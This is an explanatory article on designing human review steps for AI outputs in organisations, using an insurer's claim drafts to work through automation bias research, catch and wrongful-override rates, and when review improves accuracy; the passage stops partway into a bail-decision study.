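# Human review of AI outputs as a built-in step of organisational processes

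## What is a human review step in a process that uses AI?

A human review step is a point in a work process at which a named person must examine an AI system's output under set rules. For example, a radiologist may have to check an AI-written report before it enters the patient's record, or a claims handler may have to approve an AI's draft before the insurer pays. Organisations add these steps because AI systems make mistakes, and someone bears the consequences of a mistake in a diagnosis or a claim. In some cases, the law also requires human oversight.

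Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft 1,000 claim decisions a week. Each draft either proposes a payment or refuses the claim and gives a reason. Twenty are wrong because, for example, the AI misread an invoice or applied an exclusion from a policy the customer does not hold. The company can rely on the employees who work with the drafts to notice errors, and train them to get better at it. It can also build a review step into the process, so that certain drafts go to a designated person whether or not anyone doubts them. Many companies do both.

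### The user's own judgement

Individual judgement is a user's own assessment of whether an AI output is right and fit for use. Dakan and Feller (2025), in *The AI Fluency Framework*, treat it as a skill people can learn. Rick Dakan teaches creative technologies at Ringling College of Art and Design, and Joseph Feller teaches information systems at University College Cork. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, helped them turn the framework into free courses, which had more than 90,000 enrolments by December 2025.

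Anthropic's *The 4D Framework* describes four competences. Delegation is deciding when to use AI and which parts of a task should stay with a person. Description is telling the system what one wants. Discernment is assessing what comes back, and diligence is taking responsibility for the finished product. The competences form two nested loops, with description and discernment inside the work and delegation and diligence around it. At the insurer, a handler who asks for a refusal letter, reads it, and asks for a clearer one is in the inner loop. Her earlier decision to let the AI write refusals and her willingness to answer for the letter once it is sent belong to the outer loop.

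Discernment has three parts, which the framework and the course define slightly differently. For Dakan and Feller, "product discernment" concerns the quality and relevance of the content, "process discernment" concerns whether the collaboration between person and AI is going well, and "performance discernment" concerns how an AI that works unattended, such as a chatbot, treats the people who meet it. In the lesson on discernment in Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, the process part instead involves inspecting how the AI reached its answer, looking for faulty logic, gaps in attention and steps that do not belong. The performance part concerns the conversation itself, and whether the AI responded to what the user asked.

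The course's version is more useful for catching errors. A refusal letter can describe a policy accurately even though it is the wrong policy for the case, and the handler will see that only if she looks at how the AI reached its answer.

Dakan and Feller put fact-checking under "deployment diligence" rather than discernment. Deployment diligence covers verifying claims, testing for accuracy and vouching for the result before release. Individual judgement in the full sense therefore includes both discernment and this part of diligence.

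All of this describes what a capable person does, but it doesn't specify when the check happens, how thorough it is or whether a second person sees the output. Anthropic teaches its learners to "verify in proportion to the stakes", which is sensible advice, but each user must still estimate the stakes and decide how much to check. Two well-trained handlers could both follow it while one recalculates every payment and the other only the large ones.

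Some users set up stricter checks for themselves. An AI interviewer questioned 129 people for Anthropic's September 2026 report, *How people check Claude's work*. They had signed up for the company's courses and were a self-selected, mostly experienced group. About half (51%) described checking output against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, their own data, a colleague or a second AI. Some of those who described missing an error had since added an approval point at each stage of a multi-step task, instead of checking only at the end. That comes close to a review step, but it is still a personal habit that the user can drop without anyone knowing.

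### The parts of a review step

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They stress that somebody has to assign this job to particular people, train them for it and give it a place in the organisation. They treat "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can hold together, like a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and also overrides its mistakes. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the person operating a system may also be only its user, while someone else oversees it.

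At the insurer, the handler who uses the drafts may also be their reviewer. Her reading counts as a review step if the company has told her which drafts to examine and what rules to apply, and if it relies on her having done so.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting such arrangements, with entries for personnel, authority, signals, frequency, decision rules, records and escalation. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for the EU's own institutions, addresses daily practice in more detail. Together, the two documents cover most of what an organisation has to decide.

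The organisation has to decide what triggers the review. It may have a person review every draft, or select drafts by amount, by type of decision or by the AI's own uncertainty. Routing is a rule that sends some outputs to a person and lets the rest go straight through. The insurer Allianz uses routing for pet insurance in Germany. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, claims about which the system is uncertain go to human experts, and in 2025 the company processed 49.7% of claims with no person involved.

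Reviewers need to be competent in the subject, and the EDPS adds that they should be trained on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, instead of checking for oneself. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, it wants more than one person to examine the case independently, with an agreed way to break a tie. Adding people can also diffuse responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they filled in their template for a hiring system with two officially designated overseers.

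Reviewer capacity is the time reviewers have in a given period to review at the depth the organisation wants. The European Data Protection Supervisor asks for a maximum workload per shift so that managers cannot quietly give reviewers more work than that time allows.

The information a reviewer sees matters as much as who she is. The EDPS list includes a plain-language summary of the reasons for each decision, a confidence score (a figure for how certain the model is) and a trail back to the underlying grounds. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which has handled Australian claims for spoiled food after power cuts since July 2025. Of its seven AI agents, one plans the work, one guards data security, and others check the cover, the weather, the signs of fraud and the sum due. The last agent summarises the others' decisions for an employee,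 who decides on the payment. An employee with only that summary could judge whether it was consistent, but she would also need the weather record to judge whether a storm really hit the customer's street.

The rules also set out what the reviewer may do, which is usually to approve the output, correct it, reject it so that a person starts again from the file, or escalate it to someone senior. The EDPS wants the power to override written into the job description, and it wants reviewers to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal when they suspect a systematic fault. If the same misapplied exclusion turns up in a dozen drafts in one morning, correcting each draft doesn't stop the system from repeating the error for other customers.

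A gate is a review step that work cannot pass without a person's approval. Whether to make a review step a gate is a separate choice that is easy to overlook. For example, an insurer might require a handler to approve each AI-drafted letter before it is posted, which is a gate. If the insurer instead posts every letter at five o'clock unless she has objected, she still reviews the same drafts with the same powers, but the step is no longer a gate. When she is ill, letters then go out unread instead of waiting for her approval.

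The last part of a review step is the record. The EDPS wants institutions to log and analyse every override and, where more than one person checks a decision, to document how often they agree. Approvals are harder to interpret, because a silent approval (one given without comment or change) leaves the same log entry whether the handler studied the file for ten minutes or clicked after two seconds. This is one reason for another item on the EDPS list, which is to insert artificial anomalies regularly and see whether operators respond. Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organisation puts into the review queue to measure how many its reviewers catch.

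### Approving, supervising and auditing

People can also be more or less directly involved with individual outputs. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished between approving an AI's output, monitoring with the power to intervene, and conducting an examination after an affected person has contested the result. She added that monitoring may cover every output or only samples, and may be a standing requirement or happen only on request.

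At the insurer, a handler who signs each draft before it goes out is approving. A team leader who monitors the hourly share of refusals and stops the system when that share suddenly triples is supervising, though she may never open a claim. An audit is a review of outputs after they have taken effect, usually of a sample. For example, an auditor might take 100 claims settled last month and decide them again. The auditor can't recall the letters, but the company can still pay a customer it wrongly refused. The EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate and asks that the sample contain both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

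The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a real-time layer, where someone corrects single outputs, from a systemic layer, where developers look at results in bulk and retrain or redesign the system. They also describe a compliance layer, which enforces legal and contractual duties. Reviewing a quarter's worth of drafts together can reveal a drift in how the AI treats one group of customers, which may not be visible in any single draft.

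Much of the literature uses "human in the loop" for approving and "human on the loop" for supervising, but usage varies. In AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a human in the loop approves each decision before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines, as quoted in law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, ask only for "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", which may go unused. Allianz's statement of its AI principles uses "human-in-the-loop" for designated people who monitor the use of AI and can intervene, a role the New Zealand guide would call "on the loop". The military-ethics guide *Principles into Practice* attributes the confusion to writers who don't say which loop they mean. It is safer to ask what the person does, to which outputs, and whether the output has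 already taken effect.

### Counting errors at the insurer

In the example of the 1,000 drafts, a draft counts as wrong if a careful handler with the whole file and enough time would have decided the claim differently. In hiring or medicine, careful experts may disagree, and then it is hard to say which outputs are wrong. The error rate, *q*, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review. Here it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

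Suppose a handler reviews all 1,000 outputs. The catch rate, *s*, is the share of wrong outputs that she finds and corrects. Replacing one wrong sum with another does not count as a catch. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes review and takes effect. The wrongful override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that she changes into wrong ones. If she doubts a correct draft, looks into it and leaves it alone, this takes some time but does not count towards *f*.

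Suppose she catches 75% of the wrong drafts and spoils 1% of the right ones. Both figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Rounded to whole claims, her week looks like this:

| | Handler leaves the draft | Handler changes the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft was right | 970 | 10 (now wrong) | 980 |
| AI draft was wrong | 5 (escaped errors) | 15 (now right) | 20 |
| Total | 975 | 25 | 1,000 |

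For *N* outputs, the number of wrong decisions after review is

*N* × [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*f*]

which comes to 5 + 9.8, or about 15. The handler has caught three quarters of the AI's errors, yet the insurer's wrong decisions have fallen only by about a quarter, from 20 to 15. The reason is that she meets 49 right drafts for every wrong one, so even a small *f* has a great deal to work on.

The two rates also tend to move together. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, psychologists' model of how people pick out a faint signal from noise. In their account, the overseer gathers cues that something is wrong until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A handler who acts on slight suspicion will correct more wrong drafts, but also spoil more right ones, than one who waits until she is nearly certain. To raise *s* without raising *f*, the insurer has to give her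 better cues or improve her skill at reading them.

The formula counts every wrong decision equally, but the insurer will want to give more weight to refusing a family whose house has burned down than to overpaying a customer by ten euros. The insurer also can't fill in most of the table from its log, which records only the totals in the bottom row (975 drafts left alone and 25 changed). Those totals would be the same if the handler had corrected all 20 errors and introduced mistakes into five good drafts.

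## Why not rely on each person's own judgement?

The handler in the table, whom the company had told to look for wrong drafts, caught 75% of them. Without a review step, the insurer's catch rate depends on how many wrong drafts employees notice while using them to get through their work. Experiments with automated advice suggest that this rate can be low, even among capable people who know that the machine makes mistakes.

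### Following the machine and missing what it misses

Automation bias takes two forms. People make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A handler at the insurer makes a commission error if she signs a drafted refusal based on an exclusion that isn't in the customer's policy. She makes an omission error if she pays a duplicate invoice because the draft proposed payment without mentioning the duplication.

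Psychologists first studied both forms in aviation. *Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that she and two colleagues published in 1999. The students kept a simulated aircraft on target with a joystick while responding to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right.

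Students with the aid responded to 59% of the six unannounced events, while students without it responded to 97%. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They thought the aid was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain these results.

In a later study, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine a cockpit in which the computer and the gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each source was. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and most went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors usually fail to check the other information, rather than checking it and dismissing it. Having the policy document available therefore won't help a claims handler catch an error if she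 doesn't open it.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89% of all events, compared with 84% for those without it. An organisation can therefore have good reason both to use such a system and to arrange for someone to catch its mistakes.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

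Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

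The doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. Since half of the recommendations they received were sound, they probably lost more than 14 points on the cases with errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether bad advice was worse than no advice.

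Some studies have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an image-analysis model. They did worse by adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, which largely explains the low rate, and one in ten of its errors did harm.

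*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis did not examine how doctors responded when the chatbot was wrong.

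### Rare errors are easier to miss

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up sooner on each image when targets were rare.

The insurer's error rate of 2% is close to the rare end of that range. A handler who reads 100 drafts a week sees about two wrong ones. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, she sees about one every five weeks and has even less reason to expect an error in any given file.

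The 30% miss rate doesn't carry over to claim files, which are not cluttered images. A better AI should still let fewer errors through overall, because there are fewer to miss. At the rates Wolfe and his colleagues measured, readers would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images when half contain one, and only three when 1% do. However, the reader also catches a smaller share of errors when they are rarer, so an organisation that counts on her to catch a fixed share will overestimate its protection.

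Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how people's reliance on an AI system could outgrow its reliability over months of use. Each satisfactory answer encourages people to rely on the system a little more, whether or not it has become more reliable, and severe failures are too rare to correct this. They call the resulting gap "calibration debt", a concept they propose but do not measure.

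Little is known about how carefully a handler reads after six months of mostly correct drafts. Skitka's students flew for little more than an hour. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use.

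### Finished-looking work

A trainee who doesn't understand a policy will often write a hesitant or muddled letter, which can warn her supervisor. A language model can write a mistaken refusal letter as fluently as a correct one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that such fluency makes automation bias more likely, but found only indirect evidence for this.

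Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week. About 12% produced an "artifact", such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. In these conversations, users were more likely than in the others to state their goal clearly (by 14.7 percentage points) and specify a format (by 14.5), but less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2), check facts (by 3.7) or question the model's reasoning (by 3.1).

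These differences are modest, and Anthropic offers innocent explanations for them. A user may test code elsewhere or show a document to a colleague, and neither would appear in the conversation. Some artifacts, such as screen designs, also contain few facts to check.

Citations can also make an answer look finished. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians with an AI system that cites sources. Each doctor answered a question alone, then saw the AI's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

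In 48 decisions, however, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder. Still, these doctors had looked at evidence before deciding, which Skitka's students failed to do. But the AI had selected that evidence. A handler who checks a refusal against the policy extract quoted in the draft is in a similar position, since the extract may come from the wrong policy.

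*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known study of professionals misled by a language model. The researchers gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but lay just outside what GPT-4 could do well. They first circulated the results in 2023, and current models are far stronger. The figures below are as reported in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves.

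| Consultants | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

Taken together, the two groups with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, and finished sooner. Lijo calculates that using AI on this task was worthwhile only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took without AI.

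The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much because its answers read well. As Lijo points out, they may also have judged correctly that a wrong answer in an experiment would have little consequence for them, and the published data can't distinguish between these explanations. The second explanation applies well beyond experiments.

### Who pays for a missed error

A handler who skips a check saves herself time, but if the draft was wrong, the customer, the complaints department and perhaps the insurer's lawyers have to deal with the consequences. She may therefore check less than the company would want, even if she estimates the AI's error rate perfectly.

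Lijo's model of checking can put numbers on this. Suppose that finding an error that is present takes κ minutes on average, and that the chance of finding it after *V* minutes is

*s* = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

so that each further minute of checking yields less than the one before. Repairing an error costs *R* minutes and an escaped error costs *c* minutes. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly *q*/κ, and each error found saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if the error rate is above

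*q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

Above that threshold, the checking time that minimises total cost is κ × ln(*q*/*q*†).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The insurer's error rate of 2% is above the threshold, and on these figures a handler should spend about 4.3 minutes checking each draft. She would catch between 11 and 12 of the 20 errors.

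If the handler counts only her own time, checking is worthwhile at an error rate of 2% only if an escaped error would take her more than 260 minutes. If other people lose most of the ten hours, she saves the most time by checking nothing. Across 1,000 drafts, the handlers would save about 73 hours a week in checking and repairs, but the extra errors would take about 115 hours of everyone else's time.

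Most handlers don't reason like this. Many would check because they care about the customer or take pride in their work. But if an insurer measures its staff by claims closed per day and never traces a wrong refusal back to the handler who made it, each check goes against the handler's own interest.

Overestimating the AI has a similar effect, because a user who believes that *q* is low will also check less. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, not people. The reviewers examined financial briefs drafted by another AI, each containing nine figures. About 30% of the briefs contained an error. Reviewers told the true rate let no wrong figure through. Those told it was 3% checked about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. They missed each of these errors because they had not looked up a line that would have exposed it.

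### Some people check much better than others

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When given wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The two groups were almost equally accurate without wrong suggestions, so an employer who looked only at their ordinary results would not have seen that the inexperienced group was more easily misled. Wrong suggestions were far more common in this study than in most real systems, so the figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes in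 practice.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors do. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. In many offices, junior staff handle the routine AI output.

People differ in more than experience. In Skitka's engine scenario, students on average preferred neither source, but one cluster leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges. If an insurer relies on individual judgement, a customer's protection depends on who handles the file.

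### What training can do

There is some evidence that training people better would help. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students in three groups worked with the fallible cockpit aid. She told the first group that they could verify the aid's instructions and the second that they must. She told the third group that they must, and also explained the two kinds of error people make with such aids and how to avoid them. Of six wrong instructions, the first group followed 3.84 on average, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59.

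The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. It had no effect on omission errors, perhaps because nothing reminds a person to check when she has received no message. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference to either kind of error. These results are compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training cannot prevent automation bias, since the best-trained group still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

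Evidence on training people to use language models is weaker than it first appears. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports another randomised trial in Pakistan, in which doctors with access to a language model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, against 42.6% for doctors without it. Both groups had taken the training, so the trial measured the benefit of the model, not of the training.

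Comparing trials is more suggestive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that an earlier trial found no significant benefit from giving doctors GPT-4, and that other work suggests larger benefits when AI support comes with training. But such trials also differ in their doctors, cases and models, any of which could explain the different results.

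Doctors who took the 20-hour course still lost 14 points to planted errors, and there was no untrained group to show whether the course reduced the loss. Consultants who received an overview of prompting did worse than those who received only GPT-4. In Dakan and Feller's terms, such an overview teaches description, but the consultants needed discernment. A course that makes people quicker and more confident with AI without teaching them how it fails could well lead them to let more errors through.

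A review step still relies on a person's judgement, so the reviewer needs expertise. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the novices did, and no procedure would have given the novices that ability. If the insurer assigns a reviewer who cannot interpret a policy, she will approve the wrong refusals along with the right ones.

### What an organisation can add

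Kasneci and Kasneci warn that even a formal human review process can fail if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Individual users can't give themselves any of these.

Protected time addresses the incentive problem most directly. If the insurer sets aside five minutes to check each draft and doesn't count them against the handler's targets, she no longer gains by skipping the check.

An organisation can also give reviewers information they could not easily gather themselves. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had received AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a traffic light for each case based on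 ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the cues added something beyond the training. Because the doctors saw both cues together, the result doesn't show which one helped.

Only an organisation can guarantee a second reviewer, but simply adding one may achieve little. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Both members of a pair watched the same screen with the same aid, and the second also had to solve arithmetic problems. Two claims handlers who read the same AI summary at the end of a busy day are in much the same situation.

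Only the company can authorise a handler to halt a system that keeps repeating an error, and even with that authority, she may not know that the error is being repeated. If one misread clause causes all 20 of the week's wrong drafts and ten handlers share the work, each sees about two and can reasonably put them down to chance. When a customer complains three months later, the complaint goes to another department, and the handler who missed the error never learns of it. If the company keeps a record that links drafts, corrections and complaints, it can tell her about the complaint and see that the 20 errors had a single cause.

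## Does a human check make the final result better?

A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if the share of wrong decisions after her review, *q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*f*, is smaller than the AI's own error rate, *q*. This is the case when

*qs* > (1 − *q*)*f*

The left side is the share of all drafts that she corrects, and the right side is the share that she spoils.

### The break-even point

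Suppose the handler at the insurer catches 60% of the wrong drafts, which is about what Lijo's model predicts for a little over four minutes of checking per draft. She corrects 12 of the week's 20 errors and misses 8. If she also spoils 1% of the 980 right drafts, she adds about 10 new errors, and the total falls only from 20 to 18. If she spoils 2%, the total rises to 28, which is more errors than if the insurer had sent the drafts out unread.

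| AI's error rate (*q*) | Wrongful override rate (*f*) | Wrong before review | Escaped errors | New errors | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 2% | 1% | 20 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| 2% | 2% | 20 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 5 | 2 | 10 | 12 |

Solving the condition for *q* gives the error rate above which review pays off in accuracy:

*q* > *f* / (*s* + *f*)

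If a handler catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs, the check breaks even when the AI is wrong about 1.6% of the time. The same handler, working just as carefully, makes the final results much better when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and much worse when it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

Breaking even on errors doesn't justify the time she spends reviewing, either. At an error rate of 2%, she spends about 72 hours reading 1,000 drafts, and the insurer ends up with two fewer wrong decisions. If each wrong decision takes up ten hours, as in Lijo's example, her review saves only 20 hours. At an error rate of 5%, she prevents about 20 wrong decisions in the same 72 hours, which saves about 200 hours.

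A better model makes the condition harder to meet because the handler has fewer errors to find and more correct drafts to spoil, as the bottom row of the table shows. Her catch rate may also fall, because rare errors are easier to miss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that more accurate output can take more work to verify for this reason.

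A rational reviewer would avoid this problem. As the model improved, she would demand stronger evidence before changing a draft, and if the model became perfect, she would approve everything. But real reviewers may not know how good the model has become. The insurer can also reduce *f* directly by having a colleague check the handler's changes. In the second row of the table, she changes only about 22 drafts a week, so a colleague could check them all in a small fraction of the time she spent on the drafts.

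### When some errors cost more than others

So far every wrong decision has counted the same. If the errors she catches cost *C* on average and the errors she introduces cost *D*, the condition becomes

*qsC* > (1 − *q*)*fD*

In the case where review raised total errors from 20 to 28, it is still worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's time, if the errors she catches are at least 1.7 times as costly as the ones she adds. An insurer's reviewer, for example, might stop 12 wrongful refusals of several thousand euros each and, out of excessive caution, approve 20 small payments that the policy did not cover.

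Some evidence suggests that reviewers find large errors more easily. In *EduPanel*, a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's score was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. A larger error on a rating scale is easier to see, but a more harmful error may not be. A refusal based on the wrong policy can leave a family without a home and look no different from a correct one. The argument that some errors do much more harm than others therefore supports human review only if reviewers catch the most harmful ones, and an organisation has to check that they do.

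### What reviewers catch and what they spoil

Few studies measure both how often reviewers catch AI errors and how often they dispute correct outputs. The EduPanel experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall and disputed 10% of the AI's correct outputs. If they had corrected every error they caught and turned every correct output they disputed into a wrong one, review would have reduced errors only at AI error rates above about 19%. In practice, the experts often disagreed with an output without changing their own rating, so they would probably have spoiled fewer correct outputs, but they would also have corrected fewer errors than they caught.

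Border agencies and police forces use face recognition to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and often have an employee review the matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 volunteers on a task close to this kind of formal review. The researchers used pairs of photographs that four commercial algorithms could mistake for the same person. Each volunteer judged nine of these false matches and three true ones, without training and without seeing the algorithm's answer.

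An operator can make these algorithms stricter to reduce false matches. At the loosest setting in the study, the algorithms wrongly matched between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, and the volunteers caught about 91% of those errors. At the strictest setting, the algorithms wrongly matched between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs, and the volunteers caught 79%. The errors that remain at the strictest setting involve people who look very alike. That setting still lets far fewer false matches through overall, because the algorithms make about a hundred times fewer of them, while the share that the volunteers miss rises only from about 9% to 21%.

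The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. With *s* at 79% and *f* at 33%, review would reduce the total number of errors only if at least about three in ten of the algorithm's matches were false. The researchers had picked the hardest true matches they could find, so *f* would be much lower in ordinary use. An agency may also accept many wrongful rejections to prevent one false match, if a rejected traveller only has to show another document while a false match could get someone arrested.

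### Is the combination better than the AI alone?

Researchers who study people working with AI usually ask whether people make better decisions with the AI than alone. For an organisation deciding whether to add a review step, it matters more whether the person and the AI together make better decisions than the AI alone. *Complementarity* means that the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person who is less accurate than the AI can make better decisions by always following it, which raises the question of why the person is involved at all.

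*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of the older evidence. It pools 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
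| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

On average, AI helped people, but using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have produced better results than combining them. The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

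Two of the experiments, by Cabrera and colleagues, show how much the result depends on the person. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews in one and classified photographs of birds in the other. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Since *q* was 27% in both, the difference must come from *s* and *f*. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI.

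The results varied widely between experiments. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments used simple classifiers that predate today's language models, but newer models don't obviously change the pattern. In one trial the paper cites, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for doctors using GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

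Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, found the same pattern when they reanalysed two clinical studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma (a skin cancer). Clinicians had estimated the probability of disease with and without AI support, in 8,723 readings across six settings. Each reading's score was 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so a perfect reading scores 1.

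In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. In the melanoma study, AI support raised the clinicians' average score by 0.084, but it was still 0.021 below the AI's. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was 0.033. On chest X-rays, the gap ranged from 0.014 to 0.025. These gaps are small, and the melanoma gap without explanations is just small enough to be due to chance.

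A hospital that tested only whether AI helped its doctors would have counted each of these results as a success. It might still have good reasons to keep the doctors in charge, because the studies tested readers on stored cases, and a score for one diagnosis leaves out everything else a doctor does for the patient.

### What a reviewer can add

In a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin, human decisions were better than an algorithm's. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature or demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 such cases. In a random half of them, the judge saw a recommendation from the algorithm, a formula called the Public Safety Assessment that uses the person's age and criminal history.

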